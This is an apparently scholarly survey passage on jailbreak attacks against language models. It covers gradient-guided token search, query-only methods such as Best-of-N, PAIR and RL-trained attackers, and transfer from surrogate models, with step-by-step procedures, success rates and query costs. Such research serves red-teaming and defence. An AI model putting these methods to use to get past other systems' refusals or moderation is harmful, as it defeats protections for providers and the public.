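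| Steps | Exact gradients | Predicted gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.5% | 11.6% |
| 2 | 31.0% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 59.9% | 17.3% |
| 10 | 72.1% | 18.7% |

Going from one step to ten roughly triples the success rate with exact gradients but adds only seven percentage points with predicted ones. The other two models show the same pattern. On Llama 2 7B, ten steps reach a success rate of 49.3% with exact gradients and 15.4% with predicted ones. On Qwen3 4B, the rates are 35.6% and 3.9%.

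The predicted gradients were rather inaccurate. In a separate one-step experiment on Qwen2.5, 61% of their components had the same sign as in the true gradient, where guessing would give 50%. The cosine similarity between the predicted and true gradients was 0.39. Ciosek and colleagues suspect that the errors build up over several steps. A wrong step changes the embeddings, so the next prediction starts from worse embeddings, and the attack does not detect this.

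A more accurate predictor doesn't always produce a more successful attack, however. In the same one-step experiment, a predictor trained on the other benchmark agreed on only 59% of the signs, but its attack succeeded 20.7% of the time, against 12.6% for the more accurate predictor and 6.1% for the exact gradient. All three attacks used the same step size, which may have suited the exact gradient badly. Single-step results like these are a poor guide to a gradient's quality, so the steady widening of the gap over ten steps is better evidence.

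### The predictor still needs the model's internals

An attacker without the weights couldn't have used this method. Ciosek and colleagues needed backward passes to get the true gradients for training, and the predictor reads the model's intermediate values every time it runs. They also say the predictor needs retraining for each use, because it learns the gradients of one model for one kind of request and target.

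For the HarmBench test, training the predictor used more gradients than the attack saved. The predictor learned from 16,640 true gradients, while 320 attacks of 25 steps each would have needed only 8,000. If we count gradients alone, the predictor would reduce the total only after about 670 attacks.

Predicted gradients reportedly let GCG process between 1.5 and 3 times as many requests per second. This gain is surprisingly large, given that the backward pass is only about 1% of GCG's computation with 512 candidates per step. A smaller batch or inefficient software could explain this, so the speed-up may not carry over to other implementations.

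### Why a rough shortlist is often enough

Swapping a token changes its embedding by a large amount, so even the exact gradient ranks swaps only roughly. A slightly rougher ranking does little harm if the candidates are then tested exactly. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that make a model behave strangely, notes that AutoPrompt and GCG use large batches to make up for inaccurate gradients. It searches only among tokens close to the current one, where the gradient estimate is more reliable.

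The effect of testing many candidates is easy to calculate. If a share p of the candidates would lower the loss, the chance that a batch of m random draws contains at least one of them is

$$1 - (1 - p)^m$$

The shares in this table are invented.

| Share of candidates that help | 32 tries | 128 tries | 512 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 12% | 40% |
| 0.5% | 15% | 47% | 92% |
| 1% | 28% | 72% | 99% |
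| 5% | 81% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

Suppose 1% of random token swaps help, compared with 5% of the swaps on a shortlist made using the gradient. With 128 tries, the random search finds a helpful swap 72% of the time and the gradient search 99.9% of the time. With 512 tries, the random search finds one 99% of the time, nearly matching the gradient search.

The gradient therefore mainly saves forward passes. To have a 99% chance of finding a helpful swap, the random search needs 459 tries and the gradient search needs 90. A backward pass takes as much compute as a few forward passes, so it is well worth running if the attacker can. An attacker who can't run one needs about five times as many tries in this example, which may be feasible.

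The gradient can still help when random and gradient-guided searches both find a helpful swap nearly every time. With 512 tries, the random batch contains about five helpful swaps on average and the gradient batch about 26. The best of 26 will usually lower the loss more than the best of five. This may be why PAL stays ahead of RAL even though RAL makes steady progress.

The difference grows when helpful swaps are rare, as they probably become late in a search. If only 0.1% of random swaps help and the gradient again raises that share fivefold, the chance that at least one of 512 tries helps is 40% without the gradient and 92% with it. No published measurement gives the real shares at each stage, so these figures show only how the advantage could change.

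Attacks on embeddings test no alternatives, so nothing makes up for a poor gradient. This would explain why predicted gradients did so much worse in these attacks.

Attackers can also improve the shortlist without a gradient. Cardoso and colleagues, who search for text that activates a chosen direction inside Gemma 2 2B, make about half of their changes with gradient-ranked tokens. For the rest, they sample tokens to which the model assigns high probability at that point in the text. Sampling takes only a forward pass, and they use the saved compute to keep more candidate prompts. Their method found stronger prompts than GCG did, but it also starts from better strings and maintains several groups of prompts, so the result doesn't show how much the extra source of tokens contributed.

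### What the search itself adds

Comparing search methods can't show how much of an attack's success comes from searching at all, so Ben-Tov and Sharif tested several changes around the search on Gemma 3 12B. They used MAC to optimise a string for one request at a time, then added each finished string to 100 new requests and had a judge model score the replies.

The largest effect came from a prompt template that other researchers had written by hand. With twenty exclamation marks in place of an optimised string, requests scored an average of 2% without the template and 72% with it. Optimising the string inside the template added at most about six percentage points, so even a perfect gradient could have contributed very little for requests in this template.

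The choice of target text also mattered. Ben-Tov and Sharif replaced the usual compliant opening with the first words of a real reply from a copy of the model modified to not refuse requests. This raised the median score by more than half, with the same search method and kind of gradient. A poor target can limit an attack even when the gradient towards it is accurate.

### The access that RAL had

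RAL does not use gradients, but it still needs the loss. Ben-Tov and Sharif gave every method the model's full logits, the most complete form of score access, so RAL could calculate the probability of each target token for every candidate string.

RAL also submits its candidates as token numbers, but most services accept only text. Ben-Tov and Sharif's software can run RAL only on language models with open weights. They also set their limit on computation, which allowed RAL roughly 256,000 tests per run, about ten times the 25,000 queries in the original paper. Someone who pays for each query, or can send only a limited number, might not be able to make up for the missing gradient with more tries.

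The benchmark does not cover text-only access. If the model returns only a refusal for each of the 32 candidates, RAL cannot determine which came closest to working, and would have to choose the next string at random, as it does its shortlist.

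## Searching by queries alone

An attacker who can't run a backward pass can use only what the model returns. RAL ranked close to GCG in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison, but it received every logit, and many services return only a few probabilities or just text. In their survey, Xu and colleagues list attacks that use gradients or scores among the most common published kinds, and attribute this to the informative feedback those attacks receive.

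### What one query reveals

Suppose the tester who wants a poem about the sea tries two strings on the cooking assistant, and it declines both times. With score access, the tester can see that the target text had a probability of 0.001 after the first string and 0.004 after the second. The losses are 6.9 and 5.5, so the second string is the better one to continue from.

With text-only access, the two attempts may look the same, but the tester could send each string many times and count the poems. If the assistant writes a poem whenever its reply begins with the target text, the first string works about once in 1,000 tries and the second about once in 250. Telling those rates apart with reasonable confidence takes roughly 2,000 replies to each string, compared with one query for each with score access. Repetition wouldn't help at temperature zero, because each string would get the same reply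 every time.

A bare success or failure carries at most one bit of information. It carries a full bit only when both outcomes are equally likely. If a share q of attempts succeeds, the average is

$$H(q) = -q \log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits per attempt. For a success rate of 1% this is 0.08 bits, and for 0.1% it is 0.01 bits. So early in a hard search, when nearly everything fails, each failure tells the attacker almost nothing, and it gives no direction for the next attempt.

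The wording of a refusal can contain a hint about how to get around it. If the assistant replies that it only discusses food, the tester might ask for a poem about the sea to print on a fish restaurant's menu. A program that swaps random tokens can't use this hint, so a person or another language model has to read the refusal and rewrite the request.

### Estimating a gradient from two queries

Mathematicians have studied how well a search can do when it sees only the values of a function. If an attacker could feed any numbers into a model and read the loss f, they could estimate its gradient with the two-point estimator:

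$$\hat{g} = \frac{f(x + s\,u) - f(x)}{s}\,u$$

Here u is a random direction and s is a small step. The fraction measures the slope along u, and multiplying it by u gives a rough estimate of the whole gradient.

The two-layer example from earlier had a gradient of (−2, −1) at the point (1, 2). In the direction u = (1, 1), the slope is −3, so the estimate is (−3, −3). In the direction u = (1, −1), the slope is −1, so the estimate is (−1, 1). Both estimates are wrong, but their average is (−2, −1), which is exactly the gradient.

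A single estimate is very noisy when there are many inputs. If u consists of random +1s and −1s, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, where d is the number of inputs. For a 20-token string with 81,920 embedding numbers, the cosine is about 0.0035. The attacker has to average many estimates or take very small steps, and either way the number of queries grows with d.

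Nesterov and Spokoiny (2017), in *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions*, proved that for convex functions, which have no false minima, methods of this kind usually need at most about d times as many iterations as gradient methods. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal Rates for Zero-Order Convex Optimization*, found that when function values are noisy, using pairs of them instead of gradients increases the error by a factor of at most about $\sqrt{d}$. Since the error shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, matching a gradient method takes about d times as many. They also proved that no method can do much better in general.

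These bounds don't apply directly to token search. An attacker who submits text can't take a small step in a random direction, and a language model's loss isn't convex. The bounds also compare query methods with methods that follow an accurate gradient, but even the exact gradient only roughly predicts how a token swap changes the loss.

It also isn't clear what d would be, because a string of 20 tokens has 81,920 embedding numbers, 640,000 one-hot entries and 20 positions. For random swaps, the number of tries depends on the share of swaps that help, not directly on the size of the vocabulary.

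Token search can also be much harder than the bounds suggest. If only one string worked and all the others had the same loss, comparing losses wouldn't help, and an attacker would have to try about half of all possible strings on average. The theory therefore doesn't predict how many queries a real attack needs, so researchers have to measure it.

### Propose, score, keep

Searches with score access repeatedly propose new strings, query the model for the score of each, and keep the best. They differ mainly in how many strings they keep and how they make new ones.

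Random search keeps one candidate at a time. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, start with 25 tokens and in each iteration change a few adjacent tokens at a random position. They keep the change if it raises the probability of a chosen first word in the reply. Each iteration takes one query, and they allow up to 10,000 iterations and ten restarts. The method is old and very simple, and *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) had already argued that simple heuristics suffice for attacks on text classifiers. That paper included baselines that choose both the position and the new word at random.

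A search that keeps one string can get stuck when no small change improves it. Beam search, which HotFlip used, keeps several strings, so one that ranks third can still lead to the best result. Genetic search, as in AutoDAN, also combines the strings it keeps, for example by joining the start of one to the end of another. Keeping more strings makes the search less likely to get stuck, but leaves fewer queries for each string if the total stays the same.

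In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) ran a genetic search on a hosted commercial model that answers fixed questions about a document, such as whether an email mentions a machine learning course. Using only the probabilities that the model returned, they searched for a short text that would turn a correct "yes" into "no" when added, without naming the subject. Each round kept the 16 best texts and made 64 new ones. With up to 2,000 queries each, 11 of 28 searches succeeded, and the successful ones took a median of 1,287 queries. On nine other collections of documents, the attack succeeded on 58 of 180 targets (32%), and the share was still rising when the queries ran out.

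Liu and colleagues also measured what the feedback contributed. They ran three searches on each of three emails, with the same starting text and 1,500 queries. The table gives the query at which the answer changed or, if it never changed, the highest probability of "no" the search reached, where 0.5 is the point at which the answer changes.

| Search | First email | Second email | Third email |
|---|---|---|---|
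| Random changes, no feedback | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Keep the best text | Changed at query 964 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Genetic search | Changed at query 1,089 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Three emails are too few to rank the two searches that used feedback, but both did far better than the one without it. The search without feedback started from the original text each time, so it never built on an earlier change, and it had no scores to show which changes were worth building on.

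An attacker can run one search and reuse the resulting text on many inputs. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues scored each candidate text by its average effect on ten documents, so a search of 5,000 candidates takes about 50,000 queries. The resulting texts, one for each of the nine collections, changed the answers for 114 of 264 new documents (43%) without further searching. Searching separately for each document changed 32%, although each of those searches had far fewer queries.

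### What the template contributes

Much of an attack's success can come from a handwritten template around the string that the search finds, as in Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests. Andriushchenko and colleagues report results on 50 requests, with and without the search. They count an attack as successful when GPT-4 gives the reply the highest grade.

| Model | Template alone | Template and random search | The same, starting from a string found for an easier request |
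|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |

The search made most of the difference on these models, but on others the template did. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with every request given the template alone. On R2D2, a model trained against GCG, the usual template with a search succeeded 12% of the time, while a second template without a search succeeded 90% of the time. On GPT-4o, the usual template never worked and random search barely helped, but a template rewritten for that model succeeded 72% of the time.

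All the searches in the table ran inside a template, so they don't show what random search would achieve on a bare request. Andriushchenko and colleagues also found the template by search, tuning its rules one at a time on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attack's query count excludes those trials and the queries spent on the easier request in the last column.

The starting text mattered for Liu and colleagues too. Standard injection phrases, which tell the model what to answer, changed none of the model's correct answers in 10,240 tests on emails. But on two of the emails where four searches had failed, a new starting text modelled on earlier successes led to a working text, after 257 queries for one and 193 for the other. These searches relied partly on queries already made in the earlier ones.

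### Asking again and again

With text alone, the simplest method is to send a request repeatedly until one reply succeeds. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) also randomly alter each copy slightly, for example by changing capital letters or scrambling some characters. They tested this on 159 requests, and people checked the replies that a model had marked as successes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the plain requests when asked once. It complied with 41% when sent up to 100 altered copies of each request, and with 78% when sent up to 10,000.

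Both changing the prompt and repeating the request matter. With 500 tries, altered requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as repeated plain ones, depending on the model. At temperature zero, repeating the plain request hardly helped.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) gives an exact way to calculate success rates for fewer tries from a stored set. If k of M stored attempts on a request succeeded, the chance that a random selection of N contains at least one success is

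$$1 - \binom{M-k}{N} \Big/ \binom{M}{N}$$

If 3 of 100 attempts succeed, at least one of ten tries would succeed 27% of the time. But *Depth, Not Breadth* warns that this describes a real attacker only if the attempts differ, either because the prompts vary or because the model or its defence behaves randomly.

Best-of-N does not use failed prompts to guide later ones, so the hundredth prompt is as random as the first. Even successful prompts, though they raised the chance of compliance, worked only about 20% of the time when Hughes and colleagues sent them again.

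Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate followed a simple curve over a wide range of N:

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = a N^{-b}$$

where a and b are constants fitted for each model. From the first 1,000 tries, the curve predicted the success rate on text requests at 10,000 tries with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, although it came out too low for the models that gave way most.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that this is a clean power law. An average over easy and hard requests can look like one even if every request follows the ordinary formula $1 - (1-p)^N$. Suppose half the requests succeed in 10% of tries and half in 0.1%. The overall success rate is 33% after 10 tries, 55% after 100 and 82% after 1,000. It rises slowly over a long range because the hard requests are still adding successes after nearly all the easy ones have succeeded. With a limited set of requests,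 the shape of the curve eventually depends on the hardest one. *Escaping Alignment* argues that this could explain the faster growth others have reported at very large N. A curve fitted to one set of requests may therefore be a poor forecast for another.

Each additional try also gives the judge another chance to be wrong. If a judge mistakenly marks one in a thousand failed replies as a success, it will report at least one success within 512 tries for 40% of requests, even on a model that never complies.

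### Attacker models that revise prompts

A language model can read a refusal and revise the prompt that led to it. Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which Chao and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives an attacker model the goal, its earlier prompts, the replies they received and a judge's grade for each reply. The attacker model writes a new prompt, and the cycle repeats. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) is in effect a beam search over such revisions. It generates several at a time, drops those that have strayed from the goal before sending them, and continues from the prompts whose replies earned the best grades.

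The judge's grade replaces the missing loss. With it, the attacker can rank a reply that partly answers above a flat refusal, but can't separate two identical refusals. An attacker who has the model's scores and knows the exact answer they want can use that answer's log-probability instead. *FlashRT* (2026) points out that this avoids generating and judging a full reply.

TAP's extra branches haven't consistently helped. In HarmBench figures quoted by Andriushchenko and colleagues, TAP succeeded on 14% of requests to Llama 2 13B and PAIR on 15%. On GPT-4 Turbo, the rates were 36% and 33%. TAP had a clearer lead on R2D2, with 61% to PAIR's 48%. GCG succeeded on only 6% of requests to R2D2, which had been trained on GCG's attacks.

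PAIR uses few queries. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran it on three models in *RL-ATTACK*, where it averaged between 29 and 57 queries per request. On the newest model, GPT-5.4-mini, its success rate was 22% when the safety classifier Llama Guard 4 judged the replies, but 3% when OpenAI's moderation service did.

### Training the attacker

PAIR's attacker model doesn't change from one request to the next. With reinforcement learning, an attacker can train the model that writes the prompts. The attacker model A, with weights θ, samples a prompt x, the target replies, and a judge turns the reply into a reward r. In its basic form the update is

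$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, r \, \nabla_\theta \log A_\theta(x)$$

with step size α. Prompts that earned a high reward become more likely. The formula contains a gradient, but it is the gradient of the attacker's own model, which the attacker can open. The target contributes only the reward.

The method therefore works with any kind of feedback, though it needs some successes to learn from. If every reward is zero, so is the update. A reward based on scores avoids this problem because it also varies among failed attempts.

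Chen and colleagues show how few queries an attack can need when it has both training and scores. They attacked BERT classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their trained attacker used an average of 13 to 16 queries per example and cut the classifiers' accuracy to about 2% or less. Four published methods that see only the classifier's label used 1,000 queries each and left an accuracy of 1.3% to 2.9%. Chen and colleagues caution that these results aren't directly comparable. The 1,000 looks like a fixed allowance, so the label-only methods may have needed fewer, and the 13 to 16 queries don't include the training. But even without training, TextFooler, an older method that uses scores, needed only 60 to 86 queries, though it left an accuracy of 4% to 10%.

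For attacks on chatbots, Chen and colleagues trained their attacker on Llama Guard's scores instead of the target's replies. Against GPT-5.4-mini, the attacker used about half as many queries as PAIR, but which of the two succeeded more often depended on the judge.

| Judge | PAIR | RL-ATTACK |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 22%, with 53 queries | 7%, with 29 queries |
| OpenAI moderation | 3%, with 57 queries | 16%, with 26 queries |

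An untrained version of the same attacker reached 2% and 16%, so training added little on this model.

*Learning to Inject* (2026) tested the value of a learned attacker more directly by comparing one with a search that used the same scoring function. The search kept the best string so far and randomly changed 30% of its tokens at each step. The learned attacker did substantially better, which the paper attributes to the attacker's ability to write coherent text.

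*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) has the widest recent comparison. It introduces Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), which grades an attacker model's prompts by the replies they get and trains the model to prefer the better ones. The table gives results on 40 requests that weren't used to train IHO. Every attack except standard PAIR could collect 512 replies per request. Jailbreak-R1 is another attacker trained by reinforcement learning. Circuit breakers are a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own intermediate values when a reply turns harmful.

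| Attack | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (white-box) | 82% | 60% | 0% |
| Best-of-N | 60% | 72% | 12% |
| PAIR, standard | 57% | 20% | 5% |
| PAIR, 512 replies | 85% | 40% | 12% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 88% | 68% | 17% |
| IHO | 97% | 80% | 72% |

Text-only attacks matched or beat GCG on all three models. With 40 requests, each figure is uncertain by up to about eight percentage points, so small differences mean little, but IHO's lead on the defended model is large. PAIR gained a lot from a larger allowance, so its low rates elsewhere are partly due to how early it stops.

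The comparison doesn't count all the work each attack requires. The limit on replies excludes GCG's loss tests, which don't generate replies, and the trained attackers had already used many replies to other requests. IHO also trained on grades from the judge that later scored it. A person who checked samples without knowing which attack had produced them found many false successes. In the worst case, the success rate based on the judge's grades was about three times the corrected rate, but IHO still outperformed the strongest competing attack.

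### When the interface returns less

A company can make these searches harder by changing what its service returns. The tester's two failed strings had target probabilities of 0.001 and 0.004. If the service rounds to two decimals, both appear as 0.00 and the tester can no longer rank them. Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *JevBreak* with models that choose among fixed answers. Until the probability of the answer they wanted became measurable, they ranked attempts by how far the leading answer's probability fell. Rounding therefore removes some feedback, but an attacker may find a signal elsewhere in the scores.

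Returning only the most likely tokens has a similar weakness. Andriushchenko and colleagues worked with the top 20 and didn't consider the limit critical, because the rest of the prompt can often make the target word likely enough to be among them.

GPT-4 Turbo returned different probabilities for the same query even at temperature zero, which made random search less effective, though it still often succeeded. Liu and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04 between identical requests and checked each promising text three more times. With that much noise, confirming an improvement of 0.01 would take about 100 queries for each of the two texts being compared. Larger improvements take far fewer queries to detect.

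Some features reveal more than the company intended. Sitawarin and colleagues' *PAL* and another attack from 2024 used a setting in OpenAI's interface that let users raise or lower the chances of particular tokens. OpenAI later stopped the setting from affecting the returned probabilities, and according to Andriushchenko and colleagues, neither attack works on OpenAI's models any more. Some services have also let users write the opening words of the model's reply, which can make a search unnecessary because the attacker can supply the opening that the search would try to produce.

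If a service returns no scores, the attacker must use a text-only method, and each attempt requires a generated reply and usually a judge. This raises the price, but not always by much. Hughes and colleagues put the cost of Best-of-N with 100 samples on GPT-4o at $9. Liu and colleagues paid about ten cents for a 2,000-query search on an email, using a much cheaper model that returns scores. At that rate, the 256,000 queries of a GCG-sized search would cost about $13.

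Rate limits can matter more than price. At one query per second, 10,000 queries take just under three hours and 256,000 take three days. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, the larger search would take more than eight months, while PAIR's few dozen queries would still fit into one day.

A company can also watch for accounts that send thousands of nearly identical requests, or many requests that its filters flag. This affects even attacks that need few queries, since a handful of flagged prompts may be enough for a ban. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* reports that its research team lost their OpenAI account during preliminary tests, despite holding a research grant for this kind of work. Chen and colleagues left out the most advanced commercial models because they expected to be banned. As a result, most published query counts come from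 open or older models, and outsiders have few for the newest commercial systems.

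## Using gradients from a surrogate model

An attacker who can't access the target model's weights can still run backward passes on another model, such as one with published weights. Researchers call the second model a surrogate, and attackers use it in two ways.

In pure transfer, the attacker runs the whole search on the surrogate and sends the finished text to the target. This requires only text-only access and can take a single query. In guided search, the attacker uses the surrogate to pick promising token swaps, tests them on the target, and keeps the one with the lowest loss there. This requires score access and usually thousands of queries.

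### One guided step

PAL, the attack by Sitawarin and colleagues, splits GCG between two models. Suppose the cooking assistant returns scores but its weights are secret. The tester who wants a poem about the sea downloads Vicuna 7B as a surrogate and runs an ordinary white-box search on it to get a starting string. Each step then goes as follows with PAL's default settings.

1. Run a forward and a backward pass on the surrogate, and list the 256 tokens with the best gradient scores at each position.
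2. Draw 128 swaps at random from these lists and run a forward pass on the surrogate for each one.
3. Keep the 32 strings with the lowest loss on the surrogate.
4. Send those 32 to the cooking assistant and compute their losses from the scores it returns.
5. Continue from the string with the lowest loss on the assistant.
6. Optionally, fine-tune the surrogate on the assistant's replies, so that it imitates the assistant more closely.

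On the kind of interface PAL was built for, scoring one target token could take two queries. Scoring 32 strings against a typical 18-token target could then take 1,152 queries per step, and a budget of 25,000 queries would run out after 21 steps. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore score the strings one target token at a time and drop any that stop matching the target while others still match. For example, a string that makes the assistant begin with "I" instead of "Sure" can be dropped after one token. This sometimes discards the string with the lowest overall loss, but it saves enough queries to run many more steps.

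The surrogate can be useful even without its gradient. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that puts a random token at a random position and uses only the surrogate's loss to filter the results. In the paper's test on a version of GPT-3.5, the attack ran 8,192 strings through the surrogate at each step and sent the best 32 to the target. The two models split text into tokens differently, so the attack tokenized each string separately for each model.

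### Ranking the swaps

Sitawarin and colleagues write that PAL's success depends on how closely the surrogate's loss approximates the target's. To choose swaps, the attacker only needs the two models' losses to rank them in roughly the same order. Suppose the current string has a loss of 4.5 on the target, and the attacker considers five swaps.

| Swap | Loss on the surrogate | Loss on the target |
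|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| B | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| C | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| D | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| E | 2.9 | 5.6 |

In pure transfer, the attacker uses the surrogate's first choice, A, which makes the loss on the target worse. In guided search, the attacker tests the surrogate's top three swaps on the target and finds B, the best of all five. Guided search works here even though the surrogate's losses are far too low and its first choice is wrong.

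A surrogate that ranks swaps in the wrong order can be worse than no surrogate. If it had ranked B and C last, the attacker would have used all three queries on swaps that raise the loss. Three swaps chosen at random would have included B or C 90% of the time.

In pure transfer, the search gets no feedback from the target model, so a long search may overfit the string to the surrogate. Zou and colleagues saw signs of this when they optimised a string on four open models. Its success rate on closed models rose during the first half of the run and then started to fall, while the loss on the open models levelled off. They found that stopping before 500 steps sometimes gave better transfer.

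Sitawarin and colleagues found something similar in guided search. Across different settings, the target's loss was lowest when the surrogate's loss was about 0.75, and searches that pushed the surrogate's loss lower did worse on the target. Within a run, the surrogate's loss often rose or stayed level while the target's fell. Even so, PAL consistently beat random proposals. They suspect that the two losses agree over strings in general, but not over the best strings from each step, which were the only ones they plotted.

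Fine-tuning the surrogate made both losses fall together, but its effect on the success rate was unclear. The rate fell from 48% to 42% on Llama 2 7B, and rose on two versions of GPT-3.5, from 78% to 84% and from 70% to 74%. Each test used 50 requests, so these are differences of two or three requests.

### Why two models might agree

Sitawarin and colleagues point out that most language models have similar architectures, that many popular training sets derive from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and that developers often fine-tune the same base model. Developers also distill larger commercial models by training their own models on the outputs. An attacker can then use the distilled model as a ready-made surrogate for the commercial one.

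Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. Zou and colleagues suggest that this is why strings they optimised on Vicuna worked much better on GPT-3.5 than on Claude 2. They proposed distilling other commercial models in the same way to see whether the attacks would then transfer better to those models.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran a test of this kind on open models. In three surrogate-target pairs, each with models from two different families, they trained the surrogate on the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in some of the surrogate's own refusals to preserve its ability to refuse. Attacks developed on the distilled surrogates transferred better to the targets than attacks developed on the original surrogates. The training included none of the target's replies to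 harmful requests, so a company can't prevent this kind of distillation just by refusing such requests.

Angell and colleagues also compared 20 open models. They gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and, for each prompt, found the 100 others with the closest intermediate values. If $G$ and $G'$ are the sets of neighbour pairs for two models, their similarity is

$$\frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}$$

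Two models that shared 50 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt would score 50/150, or one third.

They then sampled ten replies from each model to each of 10,329 jailbreak prompts, and used AUROC to measure how well a prompt's average score on one model (the source) predicted whether it would succeed on another (the target). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target had a higher score on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. No pair of very similar models had a low AUROC, although some dissimilar pairs had a high one. The relationship between similarity and AUROC was tighter among models with at least 14 billion weights.

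This supports the idea that similar models rank attacks similarly. But Angell and colleagues ranked whole prompts made by 33 different strategies, and those prompts differ from one another much more than two strings that are one token apart. A model could predict which strategy will work and still predict the effects of single-token swaps poorly.

Sharing a base model doesn't guarantee that attacks transfer. *Snare* (2026) compares models from three families with versions of the same models fitted with LoRA adapters, which are small trained add-ons. Strings optimised on the original models almost never worked on the adapted ones, or vice versa. These adapters were designed as a defence against gradient-based search, so attacks may transfer better after ordinary fine-tuning.

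A surrogate's size can affect how well it works, even within a model family. In guided searches on Vicuna models, Hayase and colleagues found that the 13B model was almost as good a surrogate for the 33B model as the 33B model itself. The 7B model was a poor surrogate for both larger models, and the 13B model was a poor surrogate for the 7B.

### The 2023 transfer results

Zou and colleagues made the transfer of adversarial strings between models well known. They optimised several strings on two Vicuna models and another on two Vicuna and two Guanaco models, each for 25 requests at once, then tested them on 388 other requests. In their introduction, they report success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on PaLM 2 and 2.1% on Claude 2, and they list the two GPT models separately in their detailed results.

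| Text added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of two strings from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 31.7% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| String from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 36.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% |
| Any of four strings | 86.6% | 46.9% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 2.1% |

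The famous figures come from the last row, which counts a success if any of four strings worked: three separate strings, and those three joined together. For PaLM 2, Zou and colleagues also checked eight replies to each prompt, so a request could have up to 32 chances to succeed. No single string succeeded more than 50% of the time on any model, except the joined string, which reached 79.6% on GPT-3.5.

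Even the single strings did far better than the plain requests on most of these models, so the attack did transfer, though unevenly. Adding the Guanaco models to the search raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but lowered it on GPT-4. These commercial models are all now several generations old. Zou and colleagues told the companies about the attack before publishing it.

### Transfer in later tests

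In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), Meade, Patel and Reddy repeated the attack against 13 open models. They optimised three strings on each of the surrogate combinations that had worked best in 2023, and measured how much each string raised the success rate over the plain request. The average gain was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B. Some strings transferred to MPT 7B and Guanaco 7B.

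Transfer was worst on Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling. All three model families had gone through preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour replies that people or another model rated higher. Models fine-tuned only on example replies were usually easier to attack, though OpenChat 3.5 was an exception. A paper that tests mainly on these easier models will therefore find more transfer.

Meade and colleagues reproduced the 2023 transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They don't claim that the 2023 results were wrong. They judged responses with Llama Guard instead of checking for refusal phrases, and they used a more varied set of requests. These changes could explain some of the difference between the two papers.

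They found no reliable transfer even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. The strings they optimised on the 13B model raised the attack success rate on that model by only four percentage points on average, so the poor transfer partly reflects a failure to find strings that worked on the surrogate. In the journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) report that strings from two newer attacks also failed on many of the models.

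Other work from 2025 reports better transfer with attacks other than GCG. *LARGO* (2025) adjusts continuous vectors and has a model turn them into text. Its highest transfer rate was 31.4%, from Llama 2 13B to Llama 2 7B, which the paper attributes to their similar architecture. It tested transfer only with strings that had already succeeded on the surrogate, so failed searches couldn't lower the rate. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models Using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* (2025) reports high success rates for strings transferred from Llama 2 or Vicuna to other open models and GPT-3.5. Its targets include Vicuna and MPT, which had not been through preference optimisation, and GPT-3.5, the only commercial model on which Meade and colleagues also saw clear transfer.

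### What successful strings have in common

GCG strings vary a lot from run to run, so a few strings per model may be misleading. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) optimised 10,000 strings on each of four open models, 100 for each of 100 requests. Most of their analysis concerns transfer between requests on the same model.

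They use a model's refusal direction, which is the average of its intermediate values on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. Earlier research had found that adding this direction to the intermediate values makes a model refuse harmless requests, and that subtracting it makes the model comply with harmful ones. If $v$ is the refusal direction, $a$ the intermediate values for a request, and $a'$ those for the same request with a string added, the string's push away from refusal is

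$$a \cdot v - a' \cdot v$$

For example, let $v = (1, 0)$. If a string moves the values from (3, 1) to (1, 2), its push is 3 − 1 = 2. The string also moves the values by 1 in a direction unrelated to refusal.

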